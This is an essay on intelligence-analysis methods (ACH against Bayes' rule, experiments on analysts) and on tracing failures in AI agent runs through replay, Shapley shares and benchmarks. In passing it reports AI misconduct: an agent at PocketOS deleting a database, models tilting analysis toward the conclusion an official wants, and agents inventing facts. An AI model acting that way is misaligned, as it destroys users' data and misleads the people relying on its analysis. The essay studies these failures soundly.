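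Suppose analysts know that a ship's manifest lists corrosion-resistant pumps, the buyer is a water company, the port of delivery is next to a desalination plant, and the ship has turned off its tracking signal. The cargo could be for a water plant or an oil refinery, or the paperwork could disguise a nuclear weapons programme. The table gives invented figures for how probable each fact would be under each hypothesis. The ACH scores are in brackets: −2 if the probability is 10 per cent or less, −1 if it is above 10 but below 40 per cent, and 0 otherwise.

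| | Water plant | Weapons programme | Oil refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest lists pumps | 80% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Buyer is a water company | 90% (0) | 50% (0) | 10% (−2) |
| Port is next to a desalination plant | 80% (0) | 50% (0) | 20% (−1) |
| Tracking signal is off | 20% (−1) | 50% (0) | 20% (−1) |
| **ACH total** | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| **Bayes' rule, hypotheses equally likely at first** | 64% | 35% | 1% |
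| **Bayes' rule, with base rates** | 91% | 8% | 1% |

ACH ranks the weapons programme first because nothing counts against it. To apply Bayes' rule, the analysts would multiply the four probabilities in each column, which gives 0.115 for the water plant, 0.0625 for the weapons programme and 0.002 for the refinery. Multiplying them assumes that the four facts are independent under each hypothesis. Dividing each product by their total gives 64, 35 and 1 per cent. The last row also accounts for base rates, meaning how common each kind of cargo is. If 60 per cent of such cargoes go to water plants, 10 per cent to weapons programmes and 30 per cent to refineries, the chance of a weapons programme falls to 8 per cent.

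The two methods give different results because the weapons hypothesis makes no firm predictions. People disguising a cargo might or might not use a water company as cover, so neither finding would contradict it. The water-plant hypothesis made three fairly firm predictions that came true, but ACH does not count them in its favor. This is a serious weakness when an opponent may be hiding something. Before the Iraq war, nearly any inspection result, including finding nothing, could fit the hypothesis that Iraq was concealing its weapons.

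A different reading of "consistent" would reverse the result. If analysts marked an item as inconsistent whenever another hypothesis made it clearly more probable, the weapons programme would score −3 and the water plant would rank first. Heuer's method does not specify which reading to use.

The ratings also depend on where each analyst draws the line between "inconsistent" (−1) and "highly inconsistent" (−2). Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against one hypothesis, giving it a score of −5, and that three items count somewhat more strongly against another. An analyst who rates all three items −2 gives the second hypothesis −6 and prefers the first. One who rates two of them −2 and the third −1 gets a tie, and one who rates all three −1 prefers the second hypothesis.

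### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the largest test of ACH on working analysts. Fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, took part during a training course. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The other 25 could work however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

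The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, again treating the facts as independent, gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent that he belonged to each tribe. The third tribe was the best answer, although the fourth was the largest.

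Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had reported on the same 50 people in 2018. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the analysts filled in a questionnaire after the task, and its results are in the 2018 paper. The average age and experience are also the same in both papers. The papers are therefore two analyses of one experiment, so counting them as independent evidence would be a small case of circular reporting.

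| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
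| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

(Some totals are smaller because not every analyst in the control group left enough working to assess.)

ACH did not help analysts find the right tribe. About a third of each group chose correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The difference in average error could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2-point reduction with ACH to an 11-point increase. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

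The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but in both groups the total was far higher. When the researchers asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the two probabilities added up to about 98 per cent in the control group and 95 per cent in the ACH group. Analysts could divide 100 per cent between two possibilities, but they seem to have judged each of the four tribes separately without checking the total.

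ACH did improve some parts of the work. More analysts considered all the evidence, and far more tested their conclusions. Their ratings of each fact's usefulness also correlated much better with a mathematical measure, at 0.68 against 0.17 in the control group. But in the ACH group, analysts who rated the facts well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. ACH has no step for base rates, which may be why so few of its users considered them. Its coarse scale also makes ties likely, and 20 of the 25 ACH analysts ranked at least two tribes equally.

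Only five of these analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and defenders of ACH could object that most of the analysts didn't follow it properly. But the rule those analysts ignored gave the wrong answer about the ship, and Dhami and colleagues consider the analysts' own approach better because it doesn't throw away relevant information.

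The analysts may have had little of the bias that ACH is meant to reduce. Only one person in the ACH group and four in the control group relied solely on supporting evidence. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who did similar tasks without ACH training, 66 per cent weighed evidence for and against, 19 per cent used only supporting evidence and 15 per cent used only contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who used both kinds considered how credible each item was, compared with a third of those who used only contrary evidence.

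### Doubtful informants and a disguised Iraq

The tribe task used exact percentages that the analysts could assume were true. Real intelligence comes from sources of varying quality, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with less reliable evidence. In each case, the participants used a background check with a result such as "likely" and two informants' claims to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each informant had a NATO code, with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A1 is the best code, while F3 means that nobody can judge the source's reliability and the information is "possibly true".

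These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions were consistent with the probabilities they had first attached to each word and code. Someone might read "likely" as 75 per cent, F3 as 55 and A1 as 95. If the background check and an F3 informant point to a street artist, but an A1 informant says the suspect is in a gang, these figures imply an 84 per cent chance that the suspect is a gang member.

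People who used ACH were no closer to the implied answers than people who used no technique. Both groups were too cautious. After the researchers adjusted the two probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, participants' answers were on average 13 points away from 50–50, whereas their own figures implied 33. The cases also came in pairs, with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points within a pair, compared with 18 for the others. That difference is borderline statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that a fixed procedure makes judgments more consistent.

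ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant's claim is as likely to be false as true, the claim should favour neither hypothesis. But ACH users typically rated such a claim as favouring what the informant had said, about a third as strongly as a claim they considered certain.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they published with Irwin in 2020, in which people's probability estimates became less coherent after they used ACH. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. ACH may therefore encourage the double counting that made one report on a ship look like three.

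Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. According to ScienceGate's *serial position effects*, a collection of abstracts, the 2016 experiment used a disguised version of the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to be swayed by the order of the evidence. The possibility that someone was lying had the greatest effect on whether people thought information was credible.

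That result is weaker than it sounds because the experiment was small. According to notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website where readers annotate documents, Whitesmith's sample was seven British intelligence staff and 39 people from King's College London. An experiment of this size would miss a medium-sized benefit more than half the time. The ACH experiments under review had six separate groups of participants in all, according to the same notes. Only three of the groups included intelligence analysts, 69 in total, and 50 of those were in the tribe experiment. The evidence against ACH is fairly consistent, but much of it comes from a few researchers, and little of it comes from tests on experienced analysts.

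### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also tried to improve the analysts' answers about the tribes afterwards. One method was recalibration, which here meant adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and the smallest adjustment is to take 5 points off each. Making the smallest adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total instead reduced it to 13. After recalibration, the difference between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared.

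The other method was to average several analysts' judgments, and most of the gain came from combining just two or three. When all 50 analysts' judgments were recalibrated and averaged, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below its original level. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did no better than a simple average.

Simple guesses that ignored the evidence would have been about as accurate as these improved estimates. Giving each tribe 25 per cent would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, about the same as the recalibrated analysts' error. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as the error from averaging all 50 analysts' answers. The researchers noticed part of this problem, because averaging random numbers reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers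 did.

Besides pulling the figures towards the middle, averaging ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, which did not happen with random numbers. The individual analysts had evidently learned something from the facts, but each one's mistakes partly hid it. This benefit depends on the analysts making different mistakes.

Recalibration can also correct a known bias in forecasts. Research on Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were well calibrated overall but underconfident. An agency whose analysts are underconfident can move their probabilities further from 50 per cent, and earlier research found that this removed much of the bias. The method needs a record of numerical forecasts and their outcomes, which many agencies don't keep.

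Analysts can also learn to use Bayes' rule. In a study that Karvetski and Mandel cite, analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses in eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent always chose the hypothesis they had called more probable. After brief training with tree diagrams that turn percentages into counts of cases, the figure rose to 83 per cent. This training targets the step that ACH handles worst, combining evidence the analyst has already assessed.

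Analysts can combine structured techniques with better forecasting methods. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that bringing the two closer together would improve analysts' judgments about the future.

### The case for the techniques

Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reviews a sample of the many studies on 12 core techniques and finds moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. It also finds that disagreement tends to improve analysis and that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity.

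But this review came before the experiments with the 50 analysts and the graffiti cases, and the earlier studies of ACH were small. Dhami and colleagues note that one had 24 participants and others had 27, and that some lacked a suitable control group. In the study of 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the experienced group showed less bias to begin with. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 students supported this. The finding counts against ACH's central rule, even though the review favours ACH overall.

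The Joint Military Intelligence College published two controlled experiments on analysts in 2000. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished intelligence papers: 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council (which produces the national estimates), and 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique. These papers generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments somewhat better. The other papers often assumed that current trends would continue.

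This is encouraging, but the way the comparison was set up favours the techniques. About half of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper that sets out several scenarios will cover more outcomes almost by definition. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique and didn't check whether any of the judgments proved correct. They present the review as a pilot for a larger study and don't claim that its findings apply to intelligence papers in general. None of the 18 papers explicitly used ACH, so the review provides little evidence about it.

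A less rigid technique may work better. TRACE is a web-based tool that supports reasoning without imposing a fixed order of steps. Its developers compared it with a step-by-step technique and with unaided reasoning, and the participants, American graduates recruited online, reasoned best with TRACE. The step-by-step technique differed from ACH, however, because it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence. The developers scored the quality of people's reasoning, which doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate.

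### Biases in both directions, and added noise

In a broader critique published in 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that structured techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. An analyst can be too confident or not confident enough, and a procedure that corrects one fault can cause or worsen the other. The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate would have benefited from more doubt, but a technique that made the Canadian analysts doubt themselves would probably have made their forecasts less accurate. The graffiti participants also drew weaker conclusions than their evidence justified. An agency therefore needs to find out which way its analysts err before it chooses a remedy.

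Their other objection is that agencies overlook noise, the random variation in judgments of the same evidence. A technique replaces one overall judgment with many small ones, such as the 48 ratings in a matrix of 12 facts and four tribes, and each can vary with the analyst or the day. These errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and the technique averages the ratings. But if the technique discards half the ratings and forces the rest into coarse categories, a slight change in a few of them can change the ranking.

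In ACH, an analyst turns evidence into ratings, ratings into totals and totals into a conclusion, and information can be lost at each step. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. They may have had good reasons, but a reader who saw only the matrix and the conclusion would not know what they were.

Karvetski and Mandel suggest that a technique may also distract analysts from the subject by making them concentrate on its steps. If so, the technique would do the most harm to the best analysts, who have the most to lose, and might still help the weakest. They offer this as a hypothesis for future research.

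### What a laboratory task leaves out

Defenders of the techniques reply that accuracy in an experiment is the wrong test. Heuer said in 2009 that the quality of the analysis was a better measure, because a well-reasoned estimate can still turn out wrong. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible. A commander who can see the assumptions and the rejected alternatives can judge how far to trust an assessment. Reviewers can also find out later where it went wrong, which is hard to do with an expert's unexplained opinion.

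Gustafson suggests that structured analysis may also explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when others did not. But those countries could also have had better intelligence, and one success isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The argument about transparency is stronger. The ship report and the Iraq estimate would both have been easier to question if they had listed other explanations for their evidence. However, a matrix makes reasoning transparent only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion, and for more than a third of the ACH analysts it apparently did not. The argument also needs its own evidence, for example that commanders given a matrix are better at telling sound assessments from poor ones. The experiments on ACH did not test this.

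Critics and defenders also disagree about what the tribe task can show. Dhami and colleagues accept that real problems are messier, with unreliable sources and no list of hypotheses, but they see no reason why ACH would help with hard problems if it doesn't help with an easy one. Their argument is plausible for the step that combines the evidence, but less so for the first step, in which analysts think of possible explanations. The task listed all four tribes, and almost everyone in both groups considered them all, so ACH could not improve that first step.

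The analysts who worked on Iraq could have scored the evidence for a chemical weapons programme perfectly and still been wrong if nobody had listed "old shells" or "a fire truck" as a possible explanation. A technique that made them add such explanations might have helped even if its scoring rule was poor. The RAND pilot weakly supports this idea, and an experiment could test it by having participants come up with the hypotheses themselves.

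In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, reported in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a third said they never used structured techniques. Many of the analysts and managers interviewed for the RAND study blamed lack of time, but the survey found no significant relation between time pressure and use. Training and belief in the techniques' value did predict use. Requiring analysts to use a technique may therefore change little unless they think it helps them.

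### AI models that apply the techniques

An AI model can fill in a large matrix in seconds, which would remove the complaint that doing so takes too long. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk for cyber threat analysts, Roberts (2025) proposes using models for the techniques that analysts should apply but often can't. Gustafson objects that agencies are pushing structured analysis aside in favour of AI, and warns that models may invent information in ways analysts don't notice. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the question.

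*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) concludes that ChatGPT 4 did better than a human expert at rating how consistent pairs of statements were, the kind of rating ACH relies on. One set of statements concerned "Track 4131", the US Navy's label for the Iranian airliner it shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking aircraft. The comparison used only one expert's ratings, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with analysts in general. Better ratings also wouldn't fix ACH's rule for combining them. But a model could estimate how probable each item of evidence is under each hypothesis and leave the arithmetic to a program that applies Bayes' rule, though the result would then depend on how good the estimates were.

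*Before the Action* (2026) is a benchmark that covers the search for possible explanations, which the tribe task left out. It gives models techniques such as ACH, assumptions checks and brainstorming as instructions for generating hypotheses. An evaluator then compares two sets of hypotheses side by side, in arbitrary order. This can show which set is better, but generating good hypotheses is only the first step in an assessment.

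Researchers scored Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the US standards for analysis and compared the results with those of human analysts, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models did best on analysing alternatives, explaining relevance and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and distinguish facts from assumptions and judgments, all of which matter when a finding is passed on. A report with those strengths and weaknesses would be persuasive but hard to check. The comparison appeared by February 2026, so newer models may do better.

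A model may also adjust its analysis to suit the person asking. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models with neutral requests and with requests that pushed them towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right on neutral requests were often the most easily swayed. If an official asks for evidence that a ship is carrying weapons parts, such a model might tilt many individual ratings towards that conclusion, and the finished matrix would look as thorough as an unbiased one. Asking the same question with the opposite slant and comparing the two matrices would be an easy way to detect this.

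*GroundWork* (2026) comes closest to helping analysts with ACH itself. In its intelligence example, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments, and the system helps compare them with a collection of documents. Its evaluation used worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether people find such a tool useful but not whether it makes them more accurate. Expert approval was also the main support for ACH before anyone tested it properly.

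Nobody appears to have repeated the 50-analyst experiment with AI. A repeat would need one group given a matrix filled in by a model, one that fills in its own and one that uses no technique, all working on problems with known answers. Some of the model's matrices should contain planted errors, because analysts who no longer rate the evidence themselves may also stop reading it.

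## Finding the step where the error began

After a failure, reviewers can use a record of the reasoning, such as an ACH matrix, to look for where it went wrong. In a chain of steps, they usually look for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This step may come long before anyone can see a problem. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give the example of a customer-service agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40.

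### Correcting one step and rerunning the rest

To test a suspect step, an investigator restores the system to its state just before that step, replaces the step's output with a correct one, and runs the later steps again. If the failure disappears, the step could be the decisive error. Several steps may pass this test. Reading the policy at step 5 would have fixed the refund, and so would entering the right amount at step 40. The earlier step counts as decisive under the usual convention, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows.

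Which error is decisive also depends on where the investigator starts the chain. At PocketOS, the database would have survived if the agent had looked up the storage volume before deleting it, or if it had chosen a different repair for the mismatched credentials. The choice of repair came first, so it is the decisive error in the agent's session. But if Railway is right that narrower access tokens existed, an investigator who starts before the session could find the decisive error in the creation of the token.

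*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a verifier meant to catch such inventions misses it at step 5, the decisive error is at step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then. The usual convention places the error at step 3. Neither answer is wrong, and which one is more useful depends on whether the goal is to improve the first agent or the verifier.

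Many failures have no step that made them inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, looking for an action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. They found such an action in only 66 cases (11.1 per cent). In most of the others, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human. An investigator can still call giving up the error, but only by convention, because the replay did not identify it as one.

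### Why reruns are costly and noisy

Few researchers run the full test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, had two AI models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted only one paper that restored a working state from the middle of a run and continued from there with the same agent, and the other counted three. More often, a person or a model reads the record of the run and judges what a correction would have changed.

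Testing every step takes many reruns, which is one reason somebody has to pick out a suspect step first. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps. They reran each correction five times and the agent's original action five times for comparison. At that rate, testing every step of an average run would take 660 reruns.

The comparison runs are necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. When Canale and Soulis went back to a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent of the reruns succeeded. An investigator who tested a useless correction with a single rerun could easily have mistaken such a success for proof that the correction worked. Even five reruns give only a rough answer. If a correction works in half of all reruns, five reruns will show one success or none about 19 per cent of the time.

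Rerunning from an early step also reruns every later step, and those steps may turn out differently. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides whether to pay a refund, and then pays it. Suppose also that it gets the decision wrong half of the time. If an investigator reruns a failed case from the greeting, the agent decides again and half of the reruns succeed, so the greeting looks like a cause. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) avoids this mistake by looking for the last step from which a rerun still clearly improves the result, which here is the decision. Comparison runs also avoid it, because runs with a reworded greeting succeed no more often than runs with the original.

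Restoring an earlier state completely can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restarted from copies that matched the saved states exactly, with a fixed script in place of an AI model. The reruns differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed all the differences. The faulty copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them only with each other would not have exposed the fault. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but nobody has measured whether they would with a real model making the decisions.

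Shah notes that models run on a company's servers can give varying answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Averaging over more reruns can reduce this noise, but it cannot generally remove a systematic shift, according to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026). For example, if a website that misled the agent has since corrected its page, every rerun will go better than the original for a reason unrelated to the step under test.

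Shorter reruns take less compute and are less noisy. Chen and colleagues watch only the three steps after a correction, because longer reruns diverge for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) goes back to a single decision and compares only the choices the model makes there. These tests can show that a correction improves what happens next, but not that it would have prevented the failure.

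Some steps cannot be rerun. An investigator can rerun an agent with a simulated payment system, but the officers who approved the Minab strike now know what happened and can't repeat their decision without that knowledge. The nearest substitute would be to give copies of the original target file, half of them with the entry corrected, to reviewers who don't know the case, and compare how many in each group approve the strike.

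### Three failures together, or either of two reports

Changing one step at a time gives misleading answers when several failures interact. Suppose the officials had not looked more closely at the report on the Chinese ship, and the boarding had gone ahead. For that to happen, the chatbot had to misidentify the cargo, the analyst had to pass the answer on, and the review had to miss the mistake. Correcting any one of these failures would have prevented the boarding, so each looks fully responsible and their shares add up to 300 per cent.

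Suppose instead that the commander received two false reports from unrelated sources, and that either alone would have led the commander to order the boarding. If an investigator corrects one, the other still triggers the boarding. By this test, neither report made a difference, even though the boarding would not have happened without them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives sensible totals in both cases. The investigator starts with no failures and adds them one at a time. Whichever failure brings about the harm when it is added gets the credit for that order, and its share is the average over all possible orders:

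*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *φᵢ* is the share of failure *i*, *n* is the number of failures, *S* is the set of failures added before *i*, and *v* is 1 if those failures are enough to cause the harm and 0 if they are not. The sum runs over all *n*! orders. Three failures can come in six orders:

| Order in which the failures are added | Failure that brings about the boarding |
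|---|---|
| Chatbot, analyst, review | Review |
| Chatbot, review, analyst | Analyst |
| Analyst, chatbot, review | Review |
| Analyst, review, chatbot | Chatbot |
| Review, chatbot, analyst | Analyst |
| Review, analyst, chatbot | Chatbot |

The boarding happens only when the last failure is added, and each failure comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. The two false reports have only two orders, and in both, whichever comes first triggers the boarding and the other adds nothing, so each gets a half.

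Shares need not be equal. If one false source had reached the commander through two intelligence services, either of which was enough, the source would get two-thirds and each service one-sixth, because the source brings about the harm in every order except the two in which it comes first. An informant like Curveball is roughly in this position.

Shah checked the method on an artificial run in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Redrawing both steps at random would still have produced a bad outcome 9 per cent of the time, which left 0.91 to divide among the steps. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. When Shah instead redrew one step at a time, the measured effects added up to more than 0.91. The test shows that the calculation works when the structure is known, but not that it works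 on real agents.

The shares measure each failure's average contribution, given a particular list of failures and a rule for when they cause harm. They are a poor guide to what to fix. In the three-failure case, correcting one failure with a share of a third prevents the boarding, while correcting one false report with a share of a half prevents nothing.

These shares also depend on how the investigator counts failures. Suppose the investigator splits the analyst's failure into two, not rereading the manifest and not asking a colleague, when either check would have exposed the mistake. Each of the four necessary failures now gets a quarter, so the analyst's total rises from a third to a half although nobody did anything differently. For this reason alone, a share cannot determine how much moral or legal responsibility someone bears.

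The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. Three failures have 8 possible combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and each combination may need several reruns. Shah therefore samples orders at random, which gives an estimate with a margin of error.

### How well models find the faulty step

Most research on automating this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. A model tries to identify both by reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time until it finds the error, or repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining record contains the error.

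Chen and colleagues report that reading the whole record at once identified the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of cases but the right step in only 12.5 to 13.5 per cent. Reading it one step at a time identified the right step more often. Naagarajan and Streif report step accuracies of 25.5 per cent on one of the benchmark's two parts and 8.8 per cent on the other.

The records in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. If an agent gives a wrong date, the records may not show whether it misread a correct document or copied the error from an incorrect one. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes it impossible to reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of the failures. They therefore collected 220 failed runs with full records, from two systems with teams of agents and one with a single coding agent. They tried the same three methods, mostly with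 GPT-4o, and added an agent that could look up parts of the record as needed.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step if the model doesn't know the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| One step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Repeated halving | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Agent that looks things up | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| The same agent with short reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

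The most useful information was what each agent had read. Without it, the step accuracy of the agent that looks things up fell from 30 to 19 per cent. Removing the description of the task and the system instead reduced it to 23 per cent, and removing both reduced it to 17. Knowing the correct result added about 4 points. The short reruns added 3 points, or about seven of the 220 failures, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

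Identifying the general cause of a failure is easier than finding the step where it began. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge that could run code and tests sorted failures on a coding benchmark into broad categories of cause. Its agreement with people was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between people.

### Disagreement about the right answer

All these accuracies are measured against a single correct answer for each failure, but experts often disagree about what that answer is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone marked. Two agreed on 27.8 per cent, and only one expert marked the other 56.1 per cent. For example, one expert might think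 an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code.

In and colleagues accept all of these answers but rank them by how many experts chose them. They ask a model for its diagnosis several times, rank its answers by how often it gave them, and score the match between the two lists from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top places. On long runs by hand-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to about 0.50 and 0.82. Asking a model ten times usually worked better than asking it three times.

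They conclude that earlier benchmarks understate how well models find this step. That is partly right, because a benchmark that accepts only one answer marks reasonable alternatives as wrong. But the new scores measure agreement with experts, who did not test their answers with reruns. Some steps that only one expert marked may have been marked by mistake, and a model that makes the same false assumptions as the experts would still score well.

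A high score can also come from patterns in a benchmark that have little to do with finding errors. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, because labels for agents that gave up tend to fall at the end. On failures where replay could confirm a step, the same rule does hardly better than chance.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, avoids disputed labels by planting the errors. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduces one error, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But the planted errors can leave traces in the wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. A simple program that looked at the words of each step separately found the faulty step in every run, while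 GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56 to 59 per cent.

Most of the three models' success depended on the agent's recorded reasoning, and their scores fell by 42 to 46 points when it was removed. In nearly all of these runs, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted error, and small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark learned to locate the error by where the reasoning stopped. These small models scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A company that chose its diagnostic tool by benchmark score could therefore get one that identifies the wrong step in ordinary failures.

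Canale and Soulis test whether a diagnosis works instead of comparing it with labels. They gave 13 models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. Each model chose one step and a replacement action for it, and the original agent continued from there. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the agent's original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest with 32.3. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

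No model succeeded on five of the failures, perhaps because these combined several independent mistakes. Single diagnoses were also unstable. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time. Agreement between models was a useful clue, since corrections at the step most other models chose gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for corrections at other steps.

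These results are the best evidence on what current models can do, but the agents that failed were small models working in a single simulated business. The test also gives full credit for a successful repair anywhere in the run, so a model can pass by correcting the refund at step 40 even if it never identifies that the agent skipped the policy at step 5. The shop would get this refund right, but the agent could skip the policy again with the next customer.

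### What records a chain must keep

To find an error by reading the record, an investigator needs each step's full input as well as its output. The input includes the agent's instructions, the messages it received and the documents it saw. The record should also show who or what acted, in what order, which tools they used and what the results were. Chen and colleagues collected all of this without changing the agents, using a program placed between the agents and the AI model to copy every request and reply.

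To rerun the steps, the investigator must also be able to restore the files and databases as they were before each step, along with the model version, its settings and any random number sequence. Using saved tool results avoids sending a payment twice during the rerun. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step and check that each result matches the original exactly before they change anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend rerunning without any correction and reporting how closely the result matches the live run. Without that check, a reader cannot tell whether a different outcome came from the correction or from an inaccurate rerun.

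The record also needs to include where each claim came from and when it was made, since a claim can go out of date, as the Minab target entry did. Two wrong reports on a ship could come from two separate failures or from one failure that was copied, and the Shapley shares differ between the two cases.

Full records can expose private information and trade secrets. Chen and colleagues used only public test tasks, and removed file paths and possible personal details before publishing. An intelligence agency or a benefits office can't choose harmless cases, so it has to restrict who can read its records and decide how long to keep them. Deleting the records too soon would hurt people affected by a false finding, who may not learn of it for years.

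Human steps usually leave the least detailed records. If each person who reviewed the Minab target entry had written a short note listing the images they compared and what they concluded, the notes would have shown whether they noticed the school.

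## Who answers for an error made along the chain

Finding the decisive error shows where a correction would have prevented the harm, but not who should explain the failure or pay for the damage. Whoever first listed the Minab building as military helped cause the strike on the school, because nobody would have aimed at it without that entry. It would be absurd to blame that person, though, because the entry was correct at the time. But the head of an agency may have to answer for an entry they never saw, if keeping the records current was the agency's job.

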